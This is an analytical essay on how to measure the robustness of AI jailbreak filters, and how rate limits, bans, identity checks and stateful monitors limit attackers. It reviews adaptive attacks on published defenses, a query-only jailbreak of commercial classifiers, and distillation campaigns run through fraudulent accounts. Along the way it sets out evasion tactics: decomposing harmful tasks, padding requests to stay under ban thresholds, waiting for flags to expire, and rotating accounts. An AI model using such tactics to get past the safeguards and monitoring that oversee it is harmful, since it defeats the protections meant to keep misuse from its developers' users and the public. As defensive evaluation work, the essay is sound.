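The usual figure for effort is the time that a successful tester needed, which leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose ten people each spend up to 40 hours attacking a filter, and two of them break it, after 12 and 28 hours. The average time to a breach is 20 hours. But the group spent 12 + 28 + (8 × 40) = 360 hours in all, or 180 hours per breach. If breaches arrive at a constant rate of one per 180 hours, the chance of at least one within t hours is:

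P(breach within t hours) = 1 − e^(−t/180)

For t = 40 this gives 20%, which matches two testers out of ten. The 20-hour average would imply 86%. Attackers who learn probably don't succeed at a constant rate, so it is best to publish the share of testers who had succeeded after each number of hours, counting those who failed in the total. A success rate is also useful if published with the budget at which it was measured.

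### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. Some of these methods were automated searches that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved on the better ones. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses. The previously reported attack success rates for most of these defenses had been near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

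Two of the defenses add instructions that remind the model what its user asked for. A fixed set of injections succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed every time. The researchers compare these results with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed to protect against new ones.

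The four separate filters did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

In these filter tests, the automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could tell when a failed attempt had come close. An attacker who sees only "blocked" has much less information and might do significantly worse. The competition partly addresses this concern, because the human participants had limited information and still beat every defense they faced. When Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on a subset of the tests, people succeeded in 100% of scenarios and the search in 69%.

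However, that 100% means only that someone in a large crowd broke each scenario. A typical participant may have broken few of them. The figure fits a threat model in which many people attack a public service and share what they find, but it is too pessimistic for one person working alone.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computation, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, not how much effort an attack takes. Their results are strong evidence that near-zero attack success rates in static tests mean very little, but weaker evidence about how long any of these defenses would delay an attacker with few resources.

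### Anthropic's filters and the count of breaches per query

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions by paying people to look for universal jailbreaks. Each participant tried to find one strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

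| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Strategies that answered all eight | Reported hours to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 27 (average for those 4) |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 100 (for that one) |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 33 (average for all 5) |
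| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 30 (for that one) |

The count per thousand queries is more useful than a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak, because it accounts for the different amounts of effort behind each row. But it isn't the probability that an attempt succeeds, since most of the queries were steps in a search. A participant who sent thousands of careless queries would lower the count and make the filter look better.

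The numbers are also small. If the previous generation and the final system were equally easy to break, chance would give the final system at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two about 15% of the time. The versions also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed partway through. The counts alone don't establish that the final system is better, but it probably is, because the new design closes specific gaps that testers had exploited.

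The hours in the last column need the same care. The column mixes strategies that got all eight questions answered with strategies that got fewer answered. On the final system, the one successful participant took 30 hours, but participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. The 30 hours indicate how much time a capable and fortunate attacker needs, while the total is more useful for judging the average effort per breach, although one breach is too few to estimate that average reliably.

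Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system, which is true if "universal" means working on all eight questions. But the one high-risk strategy must have worked on six or seven, which would make it universal under the paper's broader definition, where a jailbreak needs to work on a majority of questions. A better group of testers may also find universal jailbreaks that the first group missed. The table shows zero for the third version too, but experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort.

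Anthropic's filters still improved. The final system was harder to break than the original version, refused less ordinary traffic (0.05%, compared with 0.38%), and cost far less to run.

### An automated attack that sees only "blocked" or "allowed"

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a team that attacks companies' models and reports the weaknesses to them. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, on two of the strongest filters in use. The attacker learned only whether the filter had blocked each input. Most earlier automated methods failed under this limit because they need richer feedback to tell whether they are making progress.

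The attack needed about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. In both cases it produced a universal jailbreak that also worked on harmful questions not used to develop it. On a checklist of technical details, the answers scored an average of 68% for Anthropic's system, after the team added some basic prompting, and 75.6% for OpenAI's. Human testers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful attack.

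The dollar figures leave out most of what made the attack difficult. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The attack also triggered the filters many times, on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. UK AISI expects that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned, and it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

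How difficult an attack looks depends on the unit used to measure it. Participants in the test of Anthropic's final system averaged about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, 660,000 attempts would take about 5,800 hours, which would make the attack look prohibitively slow. But a program can send them much faster, and at about 2,000 queries per dollar, money is no obstacle. The main constraint is then the number of queries the service will tolerate, which a tester who reports only hours or only dollars would miss.

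### How many hours an expert team needs

UK AISI also records how long its own team takes to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the head of that team, compares two models released six months apart. The earlier one took about ten minutes to jailbreak, using an attack that was already public, and the later one took more than seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the difference as a fortyfold increase in expert effort for requests about biological misuse.

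The protection often covers only some kinds of harm. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. More capable models were only slightly more robust, and Davies credits the gains mainly to companies' investment in separate filters and additional training.

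Results from 2026 concern cybersecurity more than biology. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same figure for what appears to be the same test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. In July, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 card that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing so far, often within hours.

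These figures don't show that progress stopped at about seven hours, because the test conditions differed. The domain changed from biology to cybersecurity, and the GPT-5.6 testers had the extra feedback described above. The attackers are also improving. Davies says the team develops more sophisticated attacks each time companies strengthen their defenses, so a constant number of hours could mean that both sides have advanced at the same rate. Davies calls hours a rough metric, which seems right. Hours are most informative when the same team attacks two models with the same access at about the same time.

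The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much results can differ for a single model. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-center chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI fixed the weakness. *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for the model, while UK AISI's experts found them repeatedly.

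These findings are compatible because the tests differ. The leaderboard deliberately excludes attacks that adapt to the target's responses. OpenAI's 0% also comes from a static test, which used one known jailbreak after a fix for it. UK AISI used human testers who could learn from generous feedback. It tested successive versions before launch, so its findings may not apply exactly to the released model, but it told OpenAI that it expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

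OpenAI's next model, Astra, seems considerably harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer work. Both checks are useful, but neither measures how many hours a skilled team would need to find a new jailbreak.

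### When more steps gain the attacker little

Attackers who learn from refusals don't always gain much by persisting. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the attacks that reworded a prompt after a refusal had most of their successes early. The study used a branching search against all three of its targets, and the first step produced 247 of the search's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, the gain from continuing had fallen sharply. A search that refined one prompt at a time against Opus 4.8 also had most of its successes in the first two rounds.

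Against Fable 5.1, the attacker hardly needed feedback. A single persuasive rewording, with no chance to respond to a refusal, succeeded on 7.6% of requests, while the full search succeeded on 8.8%. Against Fable 5, the rates were 0.4% and 5.0%. Developers would have missed this weakness to a single rewording if they had assumed that a newer version would be at least as robust, or if they had tested only elaborate attacks.

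This is good evidence that a company shouldn't judge its exposure by the length of the attacks in its tests. If attackers get the easy requests through on the first or second try, a limit on long sessions won't stop them. It is weaker evidence that persistence stops helping the attacker. The branching search was limited to three steps, so it could not have found an attack that takes 30 hours of work. The requests left for later steps are also the harder ones. The attacker was a fairly small open model that started afresh on each request, whereas someone looking for a universal jailbreak applies lessons from one request to the next and may succeed only at the end.

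The study left out the filters and account monitoring that normally protect these models. Those defenses would lower the success rates. They might also change the pattern, since an attacker may get past the model's own refusals quickly and then spend most of the time on the filter. UK AISI found it much easier to develop jailbreaks of the model itself than attacks on the filters.

### What should count as robust

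Researchers disagree about how to describe a defense that only a skilled or well-funded attacker can break. Nasr and colleagues take the strict position that a defense is not robust if any adaptive attack breaks it, and that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computation. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) similarly calls current safeguards "not robust" because researchers consistently find ways around them.

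Companies tend to set a different goal. OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have fewer queries and less time to develop an attack. By that standard, UK AISI's success against the classifiers after months of work doesn't show that they failed at their purpose.

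The two positions are closer than they sound, because those who hold the strict one also accept that a defense can be secure if breaking it takes enough computation. Encryption is secure in practice because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues deny that a day or so on a cluster of rented processors is an obstacle of the same kind. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how hard an attack must be, and for whom.

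Past experience supports the strict standard. For more than a decade, researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have watched defenses pass weak tests and then fail against variants of known attacks. Developers who can choose the attacker's budget have an obvious incentive to pick one their defense can withstand. A strict standard removes that incentive and gives testers a reason to keep going after their first few attacks fail.

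Its weakness is that it gives every current filter the same grade. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, but some took minutes and others hours. *AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs the leaderboard, estimates in its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol the same way would cost more than $14,000, if it is possible at all. That difference matters a lot if the attacker has a few hundred dollars and no expertise. Even Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

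The cost to the first attacker is a fair measure of a filter's protection only if the jailbreak stays private or the company fixes it quickly. If someone spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it before the company fixes it, the cost is $14 each, and the other 999 need no skill. Reusing a method also spreads its development cost. UK AISI spent months developing a method, which then ran against a second company's filter for $210.

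FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so a filter that is hard to break at one company may send the attacker to a company whose filter is easier to break. This reduces the benefit of a strong filter wherever a weaker model can provide the same help. It matters less for the most capable models, because an attacker who needs abilities that only they have can't switch to another model.

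The right standard for a filter depends on how the harm accumulates. In fraud, thousands of people each do limited damage, so a filter that makes most of them give up prevents most of the harm, even if experts can still get through. The same filter may be inadequate for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because one determined group may be enough to cause that harm, and it may well have more than $14,000 to spend.

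## Limiting attempts with rate limits, bans and identity checks

A filter that skilled attackers can eventually break may still be good enough if they run out of attempts first. Companies limit attempts by capping how quickly each account can send requests, closing accounts that break the rules, and checking the identity of people who open them. These measures limit how many requests an attacker can send, but they don't make the filter more accurate. The number an attacker can send depends largely on how easily they can replace a closed account.

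### Rate limits

An attacker's supply of attempts is a simple product:

attempts = rate per account × number of accounts × time

A rate limit restricts how fast each account can send queries, but not how many an attacker can send in total. UK AISI used 660,000 queries to break Anthropic's filters. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, sending that many would take one account 660 days, but 100 accounts could do it in under a week.

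Some real campaigns have used far more than 100 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their alleged aim was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If each account sent 1,000 queries a day, 24,000 accounts could send 16 million queries in 16 hours. Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about two queries a day to make the same campaign take a year, and that limit would make the service useless to most customers.

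Rate limits work better against attackers in a hurry. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Delay hurts a distiller who has to keep up with new releases, but someone looking for a single dangerous answer may be willing to wait a year.

### What a ban adds

A ban can limit the total number of attempts as well as their speed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability f, it fails and the company flags it. Otherwise it fails without a flag, and the attacker loses only time. The company closes an account at its b-th flag, and the attacker has m accounts, so the attacker runs out of accounts after b × m flags.

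Unflagged failures change nothing, so they drop out of the calculation. Of the attempts that either succeed or draw a flag, a share f/(p + f) draw a flag. The attacker fails only if b × m flags arrive before the first success. So:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (f/(p + f))^(bm)

Suppose a strong filter lets through 1 attempt in 10,000, and the company flags half of all attempts and closes an account at its fifth flag. An attacker with one account has about a 0.1% chance of success. With 1,000 accounts, the chance is about 63%. The table shows how these chances change if the company is more lenient or the attacker draws fewer flags.

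| Accounts | 50% flagged, closed at 5th flag | 50% flagged, closed at 10th flag | 1% flagged, closed at 5th flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 39% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% | almost 100% |

The rate limit doesn't appear in the formula. An account lasts about b/f attempts, or ten in the first column, so 1,000 accounts provide about 10,000 attempts whether the attacker uses them in a day or a year. The company should worry about failures it doesn't flag. In the last column, the attacker's failed attempts look innocent, so each account lasts about 500 attempts, and 20 accounts provide as many attempts as 1,000 do in the first column.

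The formula also treats m as fixed. In the networks that Anthropic describes, a new account replaces each one it bans, so the number of accounts grows over time and the ban only limits the rate of attempts. An attacker who opens 100 accounts a day and gets ten attempts from each before it is banned can make 1,000 attempts a day indefinitely. A single account could do the same under a limit of 1,000 queries a day with no bans.

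The number of accounts a company closes is a poor measure of how many attackers it stops. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. From that total alone, readers can't tell whether 832 people gave up or a much smaller group kept returning with new accounts.

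### Assumptions that can fail

The ban formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so using an average p can mislead, as it does in the simple formula for repeated attempts.

It also assumes that the attacker learns nothing, which is usually the more dangerous mistake. An attacker may lose 900 accounts while searching for a universal jailbreak and then need only one account to use it. If the finished jailbreak works half the time and is flagged 5% of the time, the attacker can get about 50 harmful answers from a single account before its fifth flag. A company that estimated p from the search would badly underestimate how many harmful answers the attacker could get from that last account.

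Another assumption is that the company judges each account separately. Linking accounts can lower the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the attacker pays for 1,000 accounts with 20 cards, 50 accounts to a card. If the company counts flags by card and closes every account on a card at the fifth flag, the attacker effectively has 20 accounts, and the chance of success falls from 63% to 2%.

Finally, the formula assumes that flags never expire. A company may reasonably want them to, since a loyal customer will collect a few over the years. But if flags expire after a month and the attacker can tell when one occurs, the attacker can stop at four flags on each account and wait for them to expire. In the first column's example, that allows about eight attempts per account per month. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker can make about 96,000 attempts in a year without losing an account, and is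 nearly certain to succeed.

### The price of fresh accounts

The same model gives a cost. On average, the attacker draws f/p flags before the first success and uses up one account for every b flags. If a fresh account costs c, then:

expected cost of accounts ≈ c × f/(b × p)

In the example, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts, which would cost $1,000 at $1 each and $20,000 at $20 each. The price of an account should include everything needed to open it, such as a phone number, a payment card, a subscription and someone's time. Free credit for new customers lowers the price.

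Bans can make an attack that draws many flags expensive, even when accounts are cheap. UK AISI's search took 660,000 queries, which cost $330. If half of those queries had been flagged and each account had been banned at its fifth flag, the search would have used up 66,000 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would have cost $66,000, 200 times as much as the queries. This is a good reason to pair filters with bans, although an attacker facing bans would probably redesign the search to draw fewer flags.

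Attackers may also share the cost of accounts with other people. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that resell access to AI models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. Those customers presumably paid too, so the revenue from an account could cover its price before Anthropic closed it.

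### Distillation campaigns

Distillation tests account controls differently than jailbreaking does, because the distiller needs a large volume of answers, each of which may look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

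Few requests in such a campaign will draw a flag, so each account can last a long time. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. But Moonshot's campaign made over 3.4 million exchanges with only "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. MiniMax's campaign was the largest, with over 13 million exchanges, and DeepSeek's was the smallest, with over 150,000.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. It describes requests routed through the developers' own services, cloud providers, third-party aggregators and a gray market of proxies known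 as "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another.

China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The ministry said distillation is common practice, including among US companies, and accused the US of double standards. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson also rejected the accusations and that the six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. Earlier in the year, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models at all, in response to an accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, according to CSET's *Ministry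 of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method. But the charge that matters for judging bans is that the companies used fraudulent accounts, and this doesn't answer it. The evidence for that charge comes largely from the accusers. Anthropic counted the accounts in its own records, competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025.

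Some support comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This makes it hard to believe that no distillation took place, but it doesn't show how anyone obtained the accounts. If Anthropic's count is even roughly right, a company planning its defenses against a well-funded attacker should allow for tens of thousands of accounts, whoever was responsible in this case.

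### Choosing what to limit

A company can apply a limit or ban to something scarcer than an account, such as a payment method. Anthropic found, for example, that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. An attacker can get more cards, but that costs money. Families and small businesses also share cards, though, so one person's misconduct could cut off the others.

Limits on an organization address another trick, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, which NSA, CISA and FBI say the accused companies did. Their advisory recommends watching for usage out of proportion to a subscription, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. These signs are useful, but a legitimate startup that has just launched a product may show all of them. Banning a whole organization also punishes every employee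 for what one of them did.

Limits on a network address are easy to apply but fairly easy to avoid. Lawfare, discussing a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes networks of hijacked devices as a cheap, low-risk way to disguise where malicious activity comes from. With such a network, one attacker can appear at many addresses. Thousands of students may reach a service through one university address, so a strict limit could lock them out while barely slowing the attacker.

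All of these limits work less well when customers reach the developer's model through another business. Third-party aggregators strip out details about their users, so the developer may have to choose between limiting an aggregator's entire traffic and leaving it alone. Moonshot's campaign used several types of account and access routes, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognize as a single operation. A limit on any shared feature works only if the developer can tell which accounts share it.

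### Delayed and silent enforcement

When a company blocks a request immediately, the attacker learns which wording failed. The company can hide this by closing accounts later, perhaps in batches, so that the attacker can't connect a ban to a particular request. The delay also makes it harder for the attacker to stop just short of the limit that triggers a ban.

Delaying a ban can be risky because the account keeps working in the meantime. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an account that stays open for an extra week can make 7,000 more attempts. With the 1-in-10,000 filter, that account would have about a 50% chance of success, compared with 0.1% if the company closes it at the fifth flag. Slowing suspicious accounts to 20 queries a day would reduce the extra attempts to 140 and the added chance to about 1.4%. The attacker may notice the slowdown, but it reveals less than a block on a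 specific request. If the filter still returns a verdict on every request, delaying bans doesn't remove that feedback, and UK AISI's attack needed no other kind.

The advisory also recommends subtly altering answers when the developer suspects an account of distillation. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make its models' output less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Unlike a block, an altered answer doesn't trigger an automatic switch to another route, and it may spoil some of the training data. However, the advisory says the accused companies test the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures. A distiller who detects altered answers learns that the developer suspects the account, but later than if the account had been closed.

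Secretly giving suspected users worse answers could harm innocent customers more than a ban would. A banned customer at least knows about the ban and can appeal, while one who receives subtly worse code or analysis may rely on it without learning that the company suspected them. The measure therefore needs stronger evidence than a temporary limit does, particularly where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

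### False bans

Companies can greatly reduce false bans, at least for typical customers, by allowing more flags before banning an account. Suppose a customer makes 2,000 requests a year, each refusal counts as a flag, and the filter refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, like the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The customer can expect one false flag a year and has about a 0.4% chance of reaching five. If five flags trigger a ban, the company would wrongly ban about 3,700 of every million such customers each year. Raising the threshold to ten would cut the expected number to less than one, while only doubling the attempts an attacker could make with each account.

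But some users draw more false flags than others. A security engineer or biologist might be falsely flagged on 1% of requests, or 20 times a year in the same example, and would almost certainly lose the account under either threshold. The average rate of false bans can therefore be low even when the service is nearly unusable for certain professions.

A company could instead ban accounts when flags exceed a certain share of their requests, so that heavy users aren't banned simply for using the service more. Attackers can get around this by padding their harmful attempts with harmless requests. If the threshold is slightly above 5% and half of all harmful attempts draw flags, sending nine harmless requests with each attempt keeps the expected share at 5%. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account could still make about 100 harmful attempts a day, with no fixed limit on the total. Random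 variation would sometimes push the account over the threshold, but the attacker could compensate with a little more padding. A sensible rule would therefore use both the number and the share of flags, with a person reviewing unclear cases.

### Identity checks and tiered access

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. If a company requires a government document and allows one account per person, m becomes the number of people whose documents the attacker can use. In the example, an attacker limited to ten identities has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% for one with 1,000 accounts. The checks also raise the price of each account, although borrowed and stolen documents can weaken both effects.

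After finding the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most often. It doesn't say how many fraudulent accounts the new checks stopped. Tightening these checks makes sense, but students, independent researchers and new companies also use these routes, and they may find it harder than a large firm to prove who they are.

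Checking everyone's identity would have larger drawbacks. The company would hold documents that connect people's names to their conversations, which may cover their health, legal troubles or politics, and a data breach could expose both. People without accepted documents would lose access, and some people who have them would stay away to remain anonymous. A wrongly banned customer can start again when accounts are easy to open, but a ban tied to a verified identity may exclude that person permanently.

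Tiered access reduces these burdens by requiring verification only from customers who need more access. Anyone can use the basic service, with low limits and strict filters, while verified customers get higher limits or fewer refusals in their field. This helps the security engineer who would otherwise keep reaching the ban threshold. It also lets the company set strict limits for new accounts without hurting its largest customers.

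Tiered access makes upper-tier accounts worth stealing. Suppose the looser filter on these accounts lets through 10% of harmful attempts, and the company flags a different 10%. A thief with one account would have a 97% chance of at least one success before the fifth flag. Developers therefore have to protect verified accounts against theft and misuse by insiders, and shouldn't treat verification as proof that each request comes from the person who passed the check.

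### Resold access

Resale creates the same gap without any theft. A reseller opens an account, passes whatever checks the company requires, and sells access to the attacker. If the company bans the reseller's account, the attacker moves to another account or another reseller. According to Rapid7, a security company, stolen access to legitimate AI services is often the default at the cheap end of the criminal market.

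The NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributes the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The tools search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. They exploit known weaknesses, and the NCSC believes that standard security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen. The tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier.

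These attacks show that account controls cover only some of the ways attackers get access to AI models. Developers can try to close resellers' accounts, but an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need an account. The attacks target ordinary organizations rather than the filters on AI models, so they don't show how often anyone defeats a ban.

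## Linking one attacker's requests across conversations and accounts

Rate limits and bans work best on attackers whose requests get flagged, and a decomposition attack may trigger very few flags. Suppose someone wants a program that steals documents. They can ask for code that finds files on a disk in one request, code that compresses them in another, and code that uploads them to a server in a third. People who write backup software ask for the same code. A stateless filter has to treat identical requests identically, so it must either refuse the backup developers or let the thief have the code. Making the filter more accurate doesn't help, because nothing in the request shows what the code is for.

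A stateful defense keeps a history of requests, groups those that seem to come from the same source, and scores each group for signs of a harmful project. If the score is high enough, it blocks the next request or passes the group to a stronger model or a human reviewer. Most of the difficulty is in the grouping. Grouping too narrowly splits one attacker's requests among what look like several harmless customers, while grouping too broadly combines harmless customers' requests into what looks like the work of one attacker.

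### Detecting near-duplicate images

Much of the early work on stateful defenses concerned image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can only submit images and read the labels usually has to try many slightly different versions of an image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting this search instead of the finished image.

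One detector stores a compact numerical code for each image an account submits. It compares each new image with the most similar ones in that account's history, and if the average distance is too small, the service closes the account. Its designers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images and measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. The detector can't catch an attacker who develops the altered image on a similar model of their own and submits it once.

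Blacklight, a detector published in 2022, compared each image with recent images from all users and rejected near-duplicates. It replaced separate account histories with a shared one, so attackers could not evade it by opening more accounts. Standard attacks never succeeded against it. Blacklight cleared its history once a day, but its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years.

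This protection failed against adaptive attacks. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that every rejection or ban reveals something about which queries the detector treats as too similar. Attacks that used this information raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four stateful detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 design. Against Blacklight on a standard set of photographs, the best attack succeeded on all 100 test images and took about 10,600 queries on average. The detectors made attackers send more queries, but the extra queries cost only $1 to $18 at commercial prices. Changing the detectors' settings didn't restore the protection.

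A defender can widen the definition of "too similar", but this also rejects more ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on how much such detectors can catch, given this trade-off. Decomposition attacks are even harder to detect by similarity, because requests for different pieces of a task don't need to resemble one another.

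### Keeping a history for each user

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for testing stateful defenses on language models. It contains 50 multiple-choice biology questions. Safety-trained models refuse them, weaker models without safeguards usually get them wrong, and several strong models that don't refuse them agree on the answers. Only about 1% of the machine-generated candidate questions met all these conditions. The selection matters because a defense achieves little by withholding an answer that attackers could get from a model on their own computer.

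GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions when asked directly and got 1.3% right. With 12 calls to GPT-5 per question, the best jailbreak raised this to 18.7% and the best decomposition attack to 50.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the attacker's gain from decomposition was closer to 25 points than 50. The gain also depended on the attacker's own model. The open model Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, so even a perfect defense around GPT-5 would not have lowered that attacker's score.

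The decomposed requests were hard to recognize one at a time. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3, an open filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on decomposed requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

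The stateful version keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and asks a model to judge them together. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent stops harmless traffic from pushing the evidence out of the history. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained filter.

An AUC of 0.86 still leaves many false alarms. When Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues set the defense to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13 to 19% of its flags were correct. (Their table gives the share of flags that were wrong but mislabels it as a false-positive rate.) The history did help when harmful requests were rare. When one request in 1,000 was harmful, 14% of the stateful defense's flags were correct, compared with 0.3% for a detector that judged each request alone.

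The design also assumes that the company can trace all of an attacker's requests to one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could rotate accounts, but argue that doing so costs money and may look unusual. That is a reasonable argument for using the defense, but it doesn't establish a limit on what an attacker with many accounts can do.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

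Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They cite an espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. The researchers wanted a monitor that could do this during an attack.

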